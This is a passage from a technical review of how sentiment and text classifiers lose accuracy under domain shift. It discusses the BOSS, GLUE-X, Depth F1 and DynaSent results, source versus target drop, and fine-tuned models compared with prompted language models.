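Choosing tests by one model's failures could also favor tests that are hard only for that model, but this seems to be a minor problem here. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of T5 on the Amazon reviews, it scored 51.11% on DynaSent, 50.93% on SemEval and 74.13% on SST, close to the smaller model's results.

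DynaSent's difficulty has little to do with its subject matter. Many of its sentences come from Yelp reviews, yet the Amazon classifier scored 89.25% on ordinary Yelp reviews and 47.38% on DynaSent. Some of DynaSent's sentences were picked out using existing classifiers because they were likely to be difficult, and people wrote others to fool a classifier. This makes DynaSent closer to a challenge set than to a natural domain shift. Its texts are also much shorter than most reviews, and its labels come from people who read each sentence, whereas Amazon's come from the reviewer's star rating.

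The label "neutral" means something different in each dataset. In the Amazon data it means three stars, which reviewers often give to products with both good and bad points. In SST it means a score in the middle fifth of a scale from very negative to very positive. Annotators often call a tweet neutral because it expresses no opinion, such as an announcement of when a concert starts. DynaSent has a separate label, "mixed", for texts with both praise and criticism. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) notes that DynaSent's test sets leave out the texts that most annotators called mixed. A classifier trained on Amazon reviews has therefore learned to use "neutral" for a kind of text that DynaSent mostly excludes, and must apply it to a kind of sentence that is rare in reviews. This is partly concept shift, and the classifier can't infer the new convention from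 Amazon reviews alone.

As a rough estimate, suppose the classifier got every neutral sentence in DynaSent wrong but kept its source accuracy of 90.94% on the positive and negative ones. If the three labels were equally common, its accuracy would be two thirds of 90.94%, or 60.6%. Its actual accuracy is 13 points lower, so it must also have mislabelled many positive and negative sentences.

Differences in how the datasets treat mild opinions may also have contributed to those errors. Yuan's team removed two-star and four-star reviews from the training data, so the classifier learned only from strong opinions and three-star reviews. DynaSent and SemEval also contain mild opinions, and the classifier may have labelled mild praise as neutral. The team removed mild opinions from SST, where accuracy fell much less. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because SST differs from the other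 two targets in several ways. A count of errors by label would help settle the question, but the published tables give only overall accuracy. Most of DynaSent's labels can at least be recovered from the text, since gpt-3.5-turbo, a prompted language model, got 74.46% of them right without being shown any examples.

Later papers have handled neutral and mild texts differently. *ELECTRA and GPT-4o* (2025) also uses a three-label version of SST, but merges "somewhat positive" with "positive" and "somewhat negative" with "negative" instead of dropping the mild sentences. Accuracy on that version can't be compared with accuracy on the BOSS version. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) avoids the neutral label by training on positive and negative film reviews and testing on 4,750 social media posts from SemEval-2017. Testing the Amazon classifier only on positive and negative texts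 would show how much of its source drop remains without the neutral ones.

### Three relations between source and target accuracy

Yuan and colleagues also asked whether classifiers with higher source accuracy have higher target accuracy. To get classifiers with a wide range of source accuracies, they varied four things:

- the size of the model, using small, base and large versions of T5 and of another pretrained model, DeBERTa;
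- the number of training examples, with five repetitions for each number;
- the length of training, with tests at every tenth of the first pass through the data and after each full pass;
- the number of weights that training could change.

They plotted each classifier's target accuracy against its source accuracy and fitted lines to the points. The results fell into three patterns.

The first was a rising straight line, which they found for sentiment, named entities and two of the three toxicity tests. They take it as a sign that what a model learns about the task from the source carries over to the target. This is plausible for sentiment, since most words of praise and blame keep their meaning across domains.

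For question answering, target performance rose slowly with source performance at first, then quickly once source performance had passed a certain point. The paper suggests that models first learn shortcuts that work only on the source, and learn the task itself later.

For natural language inference, target accuracy first fell and then rose as source accuracy improved, so the plotted points formed a V. The proposed explanation is again a shortcut, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another by how many words they share. A moderately accurate model may learn the shortcut better than a weak one and therefore do worse on a target where the shortcut fails, while a strong model learns to ignore it.

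One test, AdvCivil, fitted none of these patterns because classifiers with higher source accuracy did worse on it. An algorithm created its examples by adding typos and distracting sentences to toxic and harmless comments from the source dataset.

Each of the three sentiment plots contains two lines. A shallow one starts at about 60% source accuracy and mainly fits the weaker T5-small classifiers, while a steeper one starts at about 85% and fits T5-base and T5-large. The authors counted this as the first pattern, a straight line, because both lines are straight and rising, but a slow rise followed by a faster one also resembles the bent line for question answering. If the two lines reflect a real difference between model sizes, a developer would need to know a classifier's size as well as its source accuracy to predict its target accuracy.

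Outlying points were also removed by hand to make the fitted lines clearer. This makes the relations look more regular than they are, and a developer with only one classifier can't know whether it is an outlier. The experiments also didn't test the explanations based on shortcuts, which would require measuring how much each classifier relied on a shortcut at each stage of training.

A classifier's source drop can grow as its source accuracy improves, even when source and target accuracy lie on a perfect straight line. If target accuracy rises by half a point for every point of source accuracy, a classifier that improves from 86% to 90% on the source gains only 2 points on the target, so its source drop grows by 2 points. In the toxicity plots with a rising line, the slope was shallow enough for this to happen.

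### Five methods for improving robustness

Yuan and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with five methods that other researchers had proposed for making classifiers more robust:

- EDA (easy data augmentation) adds altered copies of the training texts, made by replacing words with synonyms and by inserting, swapping or deleting words at random.
- FreeLB makes small changes to the numbers that represent each word, choosing changes that increase the classifier's error, and trains the classifier to give the right label anyway.
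- Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the classifier already labels correctly with high confidence.
- Label smoothing trains the classifier to give the correct label a probability slightly below 1, which discourages extreme confidence.
- The ensemble method combines the classifier during training with a weaker one that picks up shortcuts, so that the main classifier has less reason to learn them.

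| Training method | Amazon (%) | DynaSent (%) | SemEval (%) | SST (%) | Mean of the three targets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.94 | 47.38 | 49.90 | 75.16 | 57.5 |
| EDA | 91.66 | 46.39 | 48.02 | 75.82 | 56.7 |
| FreeLB | 91.39 | 47.94 | 47.88 | 76.66 | 57.5 |
| Focal loss | 91.02 | 46.20 | 50.11 | 76.76 | 57.7 |
| Label smoothing | 90.19 | 47.31 | 46.35 | 76.19 | 56.6 |
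| Ensemble | 50.72 | 41.83 | 54.98 | 63.36 | 53.4 |

Four of the five methods improved accuracy on SST by 0.7 to 1.6 points, but no method beat ordinary fine-tuning on all three targets. Focal loss had the highest mean, only 0.2 points above that of ordinary fine-tuning. Across all five tasks, FreeLB was the only method that helped on more than half of the datasets.

The ensemble had the highest accuracy of any method on SemEval, even though it lost 40 points on the source dataset. This could happen if the ensemble had become more inclined to answer "neutral" and the Amazon classifier normally misses many neutral tweets. In that case, the gain would be weak evidence of robustness.

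The table gives no spread across training runs, but the toxicity results show how large it might be. The paper reports the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments in two tables that should agree but don't. The two figures are 57.47% and 50.67% for AdvCivil, and 68.83% and 65.74% for ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated statements. If they come from two training runs, chance could account for FreeLB's gain of 6.1 points on AdvCivil. The toxicity figures for EDA are identical to those for ordinary fine-tuning on all four datasets, which looks like a copying error.

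The BOSS paper's conclusion that ordinary fine-tuning is hard to beat is still reasonable and agrees with the results on Amazon-WILDS, where standard training outscored four other methods. But BOSS's sentiment tests may be unfair to the methods it compares with fine-tuning. If many errors come from differences in what "neutral" means across datasets, no method trained only on Amazon reviews can be expected to correct them. A fairer test would use target datasets that are hard for other reasons.

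### GLUE-X

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) chose the targets in *GLUE-X* without first checking which ones a classifier would fail on. They kept the training data for eight tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of language tasks, and added 13 datasets from other domains that use the same labels. The sentiment classifiers train on the two-label version of SST and are tested on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian shopping site Flipkart. Yuan's team criticized this approach for relying on popular datasets without a systematic procedure for choosing them. For sentiment, however, it has two advantages: all the targets are naturally occurring reviews, and there is no neutral label to interpret.

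Even the smallest sentiment target has 50,000 reviews, so an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of only about 0.13 points. The choice of test reviews therefore has almost no effect on measured accuracy, but a large test set doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

Yang's team tested about 20 pretrained models and reported an average fall from source to target of 20.05%, measured relative to source performance rather than in points. The best model, ELECTRA-large, averaged 89.18 on the source data and 74.62 on the targets, a fall of 14.6 points or 16.3%. The averages cover all eight tasks, mix several measures of performance, and include HANS, a challenge set for inference between sentences, so they don't show how much accuracy a sentiment classifier loses on a new kind of review.

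To find out how hard the targets are for people, Yang and colleagues gave annotators instructions and a few examples from the source, then asked them to label 1,000 texts from each target. The annotators scored 81.3% on average, 6.7 points higher than ELECTRA-large. Since they also got nearly a fifth of the answers wrong, some of the models' errors probably come from ambiguous texts or doubtful labels. The comparison doesn't show how many, because the annotators had seen only a few source examples and might have done better with more practice.

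Model size predicted performance on the targets poorly. ELECTRA-large, with 334 million weights, scored higher than T5-large, which has 738 million and averaged 72.81. Yang and colleagues concluded that architecture matters somewhat more than the number of weights, but their models also differ in pretraining data and method, as BERT and RoBERTa do.

They also tested two-stage fine-tuning, which trains only the output layer first and then the whole network. This keeps the layer's random starting values from distorting the pretrained weights. It performed slightly better on the targets than ordinary fine-tuning.

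In most GLUE-X text classification tasks, source and target performance were linearly related, as they were for sentiment in BOSS. GLUE-X compares only fully trained classifiers, whereas BOSS also includes classifiers trained on few examples or stopped early. This difference may partly explain why the relationship bends or reverses more often in BOSS.

### Depth F1

A single accuracy score across a target domain can hide failures on the texts least like the training data. If most reviews of kitchen appliances resemble the phone reviews a classifier was trained on, it can score well even if it mislabels nearly all of the unusual ones. *Depth F1* (Seegmiller, Gatto and Preum, 2024) proposes a score that gives unusual texts more weight.

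They first convert every source and target text into an embedding. The cosine distance between two embeddings is 0 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The depth of a text t is

D(t) = 2 − (average cosine distance from t to the source texts),

so a text that resembles the source has a high depth. The source text with the greatest depth, m, serves as a reference point. The weight of a target text is then

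w(t) = (D(m) − D(t)) / (sum of D(m) − D(u) over all target texts u).

The weights add up to 1, and texts unlike the source get the largest ones.

The score itself is a weighted version of F1, a common alternative to accuracy. For the label "positive", F1 is

2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of positive reviews that the classifier labels correctly, FP is the number of other reviews it labels positive, and FN is the number of positive reviews it misses. In Depth F1, each review counts by its weight instead of counting as one.

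In an invented example, three positive reviews have depths of 1.5, 1.4 and 1.1, and the reference depth is 1.6. The differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, so the weights are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625. If the classifier gets only the least familiar review wrong, ordinary F1 is 4/5, or 0.80. In the weighted version, TP is 0.375 and FN is 0.625, so Depth F1 is 0.75/1.375, or 0.55. If the classifier gets only the most familiar review wrong, F1 is still 0.80 but Depth F1 is 0.93.

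A researcher can make the test stricter by leaving out target texts whose weights fall below a chosen percentile, λ. With λ set to 90, only the 10% of texts least like the source count. Seegmiller and colleagues used 1,000 texts from each target, so the score would then depend on about 100, and the weights reduce the effective number further.

They also used depth to compare whole domains. Their statistic Q is the probability that a randomly chosen source text has no greater depth than a randomly chosen target text. It is about 0.5 if the two domains are alike and lower if the target is less familiar. Q was 0.33 from Yelp to phone reviews, 0.34 from phone reviews to baby product reviews, and 0.35 from all three combined to IMDb film reviews. A source that combines several domains is more spread out, so its own texts have lower depths and an outside text stands out less. This may explain why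 Q was no lower for film reviews than for the two product domains.

Unfamiliar texts are not always harder to classify, and the data behind BOSS provide a rough check. For each of seven inference datasets, Yuan and colleagues published its similarity to the source dataset and the accuracy on it of a classifier trained on the source. Kendall's tau between similarity and accuracy is −0.05, where a strong positive value would be expected if greater similarity made a dataset easier. For seven toxicity datasets it is −0.24, or 0.07 without AdvCivil, whose texts are altered copies of source comments. This is weak evidence about natural shifts, because several of the datasets are challenge sets and two of the inference datasets have only two labels. Dataset averages can also hide a relation between familiarity and accuracy among individual texts.

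Depth F1 can still be useful if similarity and difficulty are unrelated, because it measures how well a classifier does on unfamiliar texts, whatever the reason. But a Depth F1 far below the ordinary F1 doesn't show that unfamiliarity caused the errors. The unusual reviews may also be vaguer, or their star ratings may fit the text less well. If so, a classifier trained on the target domain would get many of the same reviews wrong.

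## Separating a harder domain from a failure to transfer

A classifier can lose accuracy on a new domain because it transfers badly or because the new domain is harder for any classifier. The source drop measures this loss without separating the two causes. Calderon and colleagues therefore argue for also reporting the target drop, which compares the classifier with one trained on the target domain.

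Suppose a classifier trained on book reviews gets 90% of book reviews and 78% of appliance reviews right, and the same model trained on appliance reviews gets 80% of appliance reviews right. The source drop is 12 points, but the target drop is only 2. Appliance reviews are harder, since even the model trained on them scores 10 points lower on them than the book-trained model does on book reviews.

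A classifier can also transfer poorly without a source drop if the target domain is easier than the source. Suppose a classifier scores 80% on its source and 84% on its target, where a classifier trained on the target would score 92%. The source drop is −4 points, which looks like perfect transfer, but the target drop is 8 points. The clothing reviews in WILDS came close to this, with almost no source drop but a target drop of 7.8 points.

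Developers can use the source drop to see how far the source test score overstates accuracy on the target. They can use the target drop to estimate how much accuracy they would gain by labelling training data from the target, which is 2 points in the first example and 8 in the second.

### Why the two averages agree

Let A(s, t) be the accuracy on domain t of a classifier trained on domain s. Then

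source drop = A(s, s) − A(s, t)

target drop = A(t, t) − A(s, t)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves A(s, s) − A(t, t), the difference between the model's accuracies when it is trained and tested within each domain. This difference changes sign when the source and target swap places. If the source drop is 10 points larger than the target drop from books to appliances, it must be 10 points smaller from appliances to books.

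The average source drop and the average target drop are therefore equal in any benchmark that tests every ordered pair of domains, weights the pairs equally and measures drops in points. With n domains, each A(d, d) is the reference for n − 1 source drops and n − 1 target drops. If each drop is a percentage of its reference accuracy, the averages can differ.

Equal averages can hide large differences between individual pairs. Here we calculate both drops in both directions from the rounded film-review accuracies from Hendrycks and colleagues.

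| Classifier | SST-2 to IMDb: source drop | SST-2 to IMDb: target drop | IMDb to SST-2: source drop | IMDb to SST-2: target drop | Average of either measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 6.7 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 2.3 | 7.15 |
| Convolutional, GloVe | 3.8 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 7.40 |
| BERT Base | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.30 |
| BERT Large | 5.3 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 4.80 |
| RoBERTa | 2.8 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 3.05 |

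The bag-of-words classifier has nearly the same source drop in both directions, but its target drop is 12.0 points in one and 2.3 in the other. Its worst source drop is 7.6 points, compared with a worst target drop of 12.0. For the convolutional network, the source drop is larger in one direction and the target drop is larger in the other.

The table also shows why the convolutional network had a smaller source drop than BERT from SST-2 to IMDb but was still less accurate on IMDb. Its target drop is more than twice that of either size of BERT. The network scored 84.8% on SST-2 when trained on SST-2 and 91.0% on IMDb when trained on IMDb, so moving to an easier domain hid most of its loss.

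Which domain is harder depends on the model. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the bag-of-words classifier was 5.3 points more accurate on IMDb than on SST-2, perhaps because longer reviews give it more words to count. RoBERTa was 1.3 points less accurate on IMDb. A target drop is therefore easiest to interpret when both accuracies come from the same model, trained in the same way.

Calderon and colleagues compared models under one set-up across a wider variety of tasks than earlier studies had used. They measured more than 14,000 domain shifts, using 21 fine-tuned models as well as language models prompted with a few examples. Fine-tuned models lost performance under domain shift, but a large source drop often reflected a move to a harder domain.

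The source drop overstates the loss from failed transfer when the target domain is harder than the source, and understates it by the same amount on the reverse shift. These errors therefore cancel in the average over a benchmark that tests every ordered pair of domains. They still matter to a developer, who usually has one source and one target and needs to know the loss in that direction.

### DynaSent

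BOSS has only one source for each task, so its average source drop can differ from its average target drop. Yuan and colleagues' sentiment classifier, trained on Amazon, had source drops of 43.6 points on DynaSent, 41.0 on SemEval and 15.8 on SST. Calculating the target drops also requires the accuracy of a classifier trained on each target.

The best evidence comes from *DynaSent*. Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) built the dataset in two rounds, first collecting sentences from Yelp and then having people write new ones. The first round has 3,600 test sentences and the second has 720, which together make up the 4,320 DynaSent test sentences in BOSS.

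The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. The last column weights the rounds by their number of test sentences.

| Classifier | Round 1 | Round 2 | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa Base, trained on round 1 and older datasets | 81.4 | 33.3 | 73.4 |
| ELECTRA Base, trained on both rounds and SST | 82.1 | 70.7 | 80.2 |
| ELECTRA Large, trained on both rounds and SST | 86.2 | 77.3 | 84.7 |
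| People (conservative estimate) | 88.0 | 90.0 | 88.3 |

The RoBERTa figures and the human estimates come from Potts and colleagues. RoBERTa scores no better than chance on round 2 because Potts and colleagues selected the test sentences to produce that result. The ELECTRA figures, from *ELECTRA and GPT-4o*, are a better reference because ELECTRA's training data included both rounds.

The Amazon classifier was 47.4% accurate on DynaSent. With the two ELECTRA models as references, the target drop is about 33 or 37 points, so between three quarters and six sevenths of the source drop remains. These figures are only estimates, because they subtract an accuracy from an F1 score and because the Amazon classifier used a different pretrained model, T5. The ELECTRA models' F1 scores should be close to their accuracies, since each label is equally common in the test data. Neither problem is likely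 to account for a drop of more than 30 points, and people find the sentences fairly easy, so DynaSent is not hard in the way that the appliance reviews were in the first example.

A large drop in score on the target data doesn't show that classifiers trained on reviews transfer badly in general, because Potts and colleagues looked for sentences that such a classifier would get wrong. They trained a first model on several datasets, including 3 million Amazon reviews and 650,000 Yelp reviews, and used it to search other Yelp reviews. Half of the sample was made up of sentences the model labelled positive from one-star reviews and sentences it labelled negative from five-star reviews. After workers had labelled the sentences, the team chose a test set on which the model scored exactly at chance, 33.3.

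That model was trained on a hundred times as many Amazon reviews as the BOSS classifier. It scored 76.6 on ordinary Amazon reviews, but its weighted score over both rounds of DynaSent would be about 37. Its target drop would be larger than the BOSS classifier's, and much of that drop would result from how the sentences were selected. The target drop corrects for sentences that are hard for every classifier, but not for sentences chosen because they are hard for classifiers trained on the source.

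### Different meanings of "neutral"

Training on the target also teaches a classifier how the target's annotators use the labels. To measure how much this usage varies, Potts and colleagues had workers relabel the SST development set under DynaSent's instructions. A sentence received a label only if at least three of the five workers agreed on it.

| Label in SST | Sentences | Given the same label by DynaSent's workers |
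|---|---|---|
| Positive | 444 | 367 (83%) |
| Negative | 428 | 359 (84%) |
| Neutral | 229 | 44 (19%) |

The workers labeled 64 of the neutral sentences positive, 57 negative and 39 mixed, and they reached no majority on the other 25. A classifier that had learned SST's use of "neutral" perfectly would therefore disagree with DynaSent's labels on most of these sentences, even if it interpreted every one correctly.

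Another experiment shows how training on the target can resolve this disagreement. Potts and colleagues continued training their first model on increasingly large samples from round 1. Its F1 on round 1 rose for all three labels. On the older datasets, its F1 fell only slightly for positive and negative texts but sharply for neutral ones. They attribute most of this pattern to the different meanings of "neutral", but note that it can also arise when a model learns accidental regularities in a dataset.

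Part of DynaSent's target drop is therefore concept shift. This part counts as a real loss if the classifier is meant to follow DynaSent's labelling rules, but not if the goal is to find out whether it recognizes praise and criticism in unfamiliar text.

### SST and SemEval

The published scores suggest that part of the source drop on SST comes from a harder domain, but they don't show how much. In *ELECTRA and GPT-4o*, ELECTRA Base scored 69.0 on the three-label version of SST and ELECTRA Large scored 71.8, although their training data included SST. A fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 75.8. The Amazon classifier's accuracy on the BOSS version of SST was 75.2%.

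Subtracting these figures would give a target drop near zero, but the test sets are too different to compare this way. The version used for ELECTRA has 2,210 sentences, and the BOSS version, which leaves out mild opinions, has 1,067. Leaving those out should make positive and negative sentences easier to recognize. But if all 389 neutral sentences remained, their share rose from 18% to 36%, and neutral is the hardest label. The two RoBERTa models that Potts's team trained partly on SST had F1 scores of 43.5 and 45.2 for neutral sentences, compared with 84 to 89 for positive and negative ones.

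The target drop on SST is probably smaller than the source drop of 15.8 points. For the two to be equal, a classifier trained on SST would have to reach 90.9% on the BOSS version. Even if it labelled every positive and negative sentence correctly, it would need to get three quarters of the neutral ones right. This seems unlikely given the low neutral scores, although removing the mild sentences would raise those scores too.

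For SemEval, the missing figure is the accuracy of the same T5 model after training on tweets. If it were 60%, the target drop would be 10 points, and most of the 41-point source drop would come from harder texts. If it were 80%, the target drop would be 30 points, and most of the source drop would come from a failure to transfer. SemEval and DynaSent have similar source drops, but the causes may differ. DynaSent's sentences are easy for people but were selected to fool classifiers, whereas a tweet may be hard for any reader who doesn't know what it refers to.

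### Limits of the target drop

The main drawback of the target drop is that it requires labelled training data from the target domain. A few hundred labelled texts are enough to estimate target accuracy, but training a good reference classifier may take thousands. A developer with that much labelled data could use the reference classifier instead, so the target drop is mainly useful in research and for deciding whether to label data from similar domains.

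The amount of training data should also be comparable across domains, and in BOSS it isn't.

| Dataset | Training texts | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 30,000 | 72 |
| DynaSent | 93,553 | 13 |
| SemEval | 6,000 | 19 |
| SST | 4,004 | 19 |

A classifier trained on only 4,004 SST sentences might do worse on SST than one trained on 30,000 Amazon reviews, even if the reviews transferred poorly. The target drop would then be small or negative because the reference was weak. Researchers can avoid this by cutting every training set to the size of the smallest, but the classifiers would then be weaker than those developers would use. It is also unclear whether to measure size in texts or words, since DynaSent has three times as many training texts as Amazon but only a little over half as many words.

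The reference classifier also adds random variation, because the target drop compares two classifiers from separate training runs, while the source drop compares one classifier's scores on two test sets. In *ELECTRA and GPT-4o*, ELECTRA Base's score on round 2 of DynaSent varied by about 1.6 points either side of its mean over two runs. Variation of that size hardly matters for a target drop of 33 points, but it could hide or reverse a drop of 2 points.

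Finally, the reference classifier may score well by exploiting shortcuts in the target's training data. When Potts and colleagues asked people to write sentences from scratch, many reported someone else's opinion and then denied it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". A classifier could learn that this pattern is usually negative without learning much about sentiment. If the pattern were also common in the test set, the reference classifier's score would rise, and the target drop would overstate how much the source classifier had failed to learn.

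To reduce this risk, Potts's team kept sentences written from scratch out of the test set. People wrote each second-round test sentence by editing a sentence from a real review, and no two test sentences share the same starting sentence. This makes copied phrases less useful, but the training and test sentences may still share subtler patterns. Testing the reference classifier on a third domain is one check. If it beats the source classifier on the target domain but does much worse on the third, its advantage may come from regularities specific to the target's data.

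## Fine-tuned classifiers compared with prompted language models

A developer who has no labelled text from a new domain can train a classifier on labelled text from another domain or prompt a large language model to do the task. A prompt for sentiment classification contains the question, the permitted labels and the text to classify. It is called few-shot if it also includes a few labelled examples and zero-shot if it includes none. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's weights.

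### The 2023 comparison on BOSS

Yuan and colleagues tried both approaches on the sentiment datasets in BOSS. The table gives accuracy in percent. All the fine-tuning used Amazon reviews.

| Model | Method | Amazon | DynaSent | SemEval | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Fine-tuned | 90.94 | 47.38 | 49.90 | 75.16 |
| T5-3B | Fine-tuned | 90.63 | 51.11 | 50.93 | 74.13 |
| T5-3B | Zero-shot | 84.55 | 33.63 | 34.27 | 37.68 |
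| LLaMA-7B | Zero-shot | 75.66 | 54.05 | 37.60 | 46.43 |
| text-davinci-003 | Zero-shot | 82.92 | 70.09 | 66.86 | 77.13 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Zero-shot | 85.63 | 74.46 | 68.33 | 77.04 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Examples from Amazon | 87.75 | 77.18 | 65.26 | 75.07 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Examples from the target | | 79.10 | 66.79 | 74.95 |

The fine-tuned T5 beat zero-shot gpt-3.5-turbo by 5.3 points on Amazon but lost to it by 27.1 on DynaSent and 18.4 on SemEval. Yuan and colleagues concluded that developers should fine-tune a model for text like the training data and prompt a large model for unfamiliar text. The sentiment results supported this advice for the two OpenAI models but not for LLaMA-7B, which beat the fine-tuned T5 only on DynaSent.

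The gaps on DynaSent and SemEval don't reliably predict the gaps on other target datasets, because of how DynaSent's creators chose its sentences and how both datasets use "neutral". On SST, gpt-3.5-turbo led by 1.9 points. With 1,067 test sentences, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

Whether a fine-tuned classifier outperforms a prompted language model depends on whether its training data match the test data. In *ELECTRA and GPT-4o*, ELECTRA Large fine-tuned on a mixture of SST and DynaSent outperformed both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini when those models were not fine-tuned, so prompting does not always win on DynaSent.

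Fine-tuned models sometimes outperformed prompted ones on out-of-distribution text in the BOSS benchmark. In natural language inference, a fine-tuned T5 scored 63.3% on WANLI, a set of machine-generated sentence pairs, while zero-shot gpt-3.5-turbo scored 49.0%.

### Product categories and the missing source drop

Calderon and colleagues compared the two approaches under a milder shift. Their sentiment data consist of airline reviews and Amazon reviews from five product categories. They fine-tuned DeBERTa Large on one domain at a time and gave each prompted model four labelled examples from one domain. API calls were expensive, so they limited this comparison to three domains and 600 test examples.

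| Model | Mean F1, same domain | Mean F1, different domain | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa Large, fine-tuned | 95.5 | 91.7 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4 | 95.2 | 94.7 | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama-2-70b | 94.1 | 93.9 | 8.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.1 | 92.9 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Orca-13b | 92.6 | 92.3 | 10.0 | 2.7 |
| Mistral-7b | 83.8 | 80.9 | 11.0 | 5.7 |

When the training data or the examples came from the same domain as the test reviews, DeBERTa and GPT-4 were practically equal. When the domains differed, GPT-4 led by 3.0 points. Calderon and colleagues state that fine-tuned models beat every prompted model outside the GPT family, both within and across domains, but their own sentiment figures show Llama-2-70b and Orca-13b ahead of DeBERTa across domains.

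The three domains with GPT-4 results were also harder than average for the classifier. Over all six domains, DeBERTa Large averaged 94.1 across domains, close to GPT-4's score on three. Without GPT-4's results on the other three, we cannot tell whether its lead would have shrunk. In natural language inference, the fine-tuned model stayed ahead across domains, scoring 89.0 to GPT-4's 86.0.

A zero-shot prompted model has not learned the task from any particular domain, so it has no source domain and no source drop. gpt-3.5-turbo is 11.2 points more accurate on Amazon than on DynaSent, but this difference is only a comparison of two test sets. With few-shot prompts, the domain of the examples can serve as the source, although four examples tie a model to a domain much less than thousands of training reviews do.

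GPT-4's worst source drop was 11.0 points, larger than DeBERTa's, but its worst target drop was 2.0. Examples from the target domain would have helped it very little, so nearly all of the 11 points came from the target domain being harder. For sentiment, differences in difficulty between domains explained on average 94% of the variation in the source drop for prompted models, compared with 34% for fine-tuned models. Target accuracy is therefore the fairest basis for comparing the two approaches.

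### Fine-tuning and prompting the same model

Comparing T5 with gpt-3.5-turbo changes the model as well as the method. Testing the same model both fine-tuned and prompted isolates the effect of fine-tuning, and the BOSS results include this comparison for T5-3B. Fine-tuning on Amazon reviews raised its accuracy on all three sentiment targets, by 17 points on DynaSent and SemEval and by 36 on SST. Zero-shot T5-3B was hardly better than guessing on DynaSent, so even badly matched training data helped.

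In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 Amazon reviews and tested it on SST-2 and Yelp, with up to six labelled examples in the prompt. The best fine-tuned version did about as well on these datasets as the original model. On Amazon reviews, the fine-tuned versions did slightly worse than the original model with examples in its prompt, even though the training data matched the test.

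Yang and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 was already good at sentiment classification and had little left to learn from fine-tuning. Their results on natural language inference and paraphrase detection fit this explanation, since fine-tuning consistently improved accuracy on unfamiliar datasets in both tasks. The comparison of best sentiment results is slightly biased towards fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model was trained on three sizes of training set and so had more chances at a high score.

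*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) gives similar evidence from newer models, though on other classification tasks, including sorting user requests by intent. Fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B raised its average accuracy under shift from 57.5% to 64.2%, while the larger Qwen3-4B stayed at about 80.4% with or without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to help on unfamiliar text when the original model is weak at the task and to make little difference when it is strong, but three pairs of experiments on different tasks are not enough to establish a general rule.

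Developers can also combine the two approaches by adding a fine-tuned classifier's predictions to a language model's prompt. In *ELECTRA and GPT-4o*, adding predictions from a fine-tuned ELECTRA Base made GPT-4o-mini more accurate than either model alone, but made fine-tuned GPT models worse. These tests used data similar to ELECTRA's training data, so they don't show whether a classifier's predictions would help on text it often misclassifies.

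### Current models

No published study appears to make a like-for-like comparison of current models on unfamiliar reviews. Such a study would fine-tune a classifier on one kind of review, prompt a recent large model, and test both on another kind with the same labels. Several 2026 papers contain part of this:

- *Emo-Jev* (2026) tests GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and other models on film-review sentences and tweets, but every method is zero-shot.
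- *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) applies Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to product reviews. The smaller model in that study had learned natural language inference instead of sentiment.
- *RoIt-XMASA* (2026) includes few-shot tests across books, films and music, but with models of 7 or 8 billion weights. Its developers also trained these models on unlabelled reviews from all three domains.

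The closest substitute is a study of emotions in social media, *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026). It sorted texts from ten datasets in five languages into joy, sadness, anger and fear, with 12,633 texts in the test set. The researchers prompted GPT-6 Luna and the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B, and fine-tuned two multilingual models that other developers had already trained on emotions. The earlier training used machine-generated texts for the model from the company tabularisai and real texts for XLM-EMO.

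The table gives macro F1 multiplied by 100. The second column leaves out two datasets because XLM-EMO's earlier training data included them.

| Model | Mean of 10 datasets | Mean of 8 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, zero-shot | 70.6 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, zero-shot | 57.1 | 53.3 |
| tabularisai, fine-tuned on the test's own dataset | 71.7 | 69.4 |
| tabularisai, fine-tuned on another dataset | 55.3 | 53.6 |
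| XLM-EMO, fine-tuned on the test's own dataset | | 69.0 |
| XLM-EMO, fine-tuned on another dataset | | 59.6 |
| XLM-EMO, without further training | | 61.6 |

GPT-6 Luna was about 15 points better than the tabularisai model fine-tuned on another dataset, and 8.5 points better than XLM-EMO. This agrees with the 2023 results. Piccolo's team expect the advantage over tabularisai to hold on new datasets, but the advantage over XLM-EMO may not, since their 95% prediction interval for a new dataset runs from XLM-EMO being 14 points better to GPT-6 Luna being 31 points better.

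Fine-tuning XLM-EMO on one other dataset lowered its score by 2 points. A developer with labelled data from only one unrelated source might therefore get better results from a public model already trained on varied data. The classifiers may have transferred so poorly partly because each was trained on only one dataset, and nine of the ten datasets had fewer than 4,300 texts.

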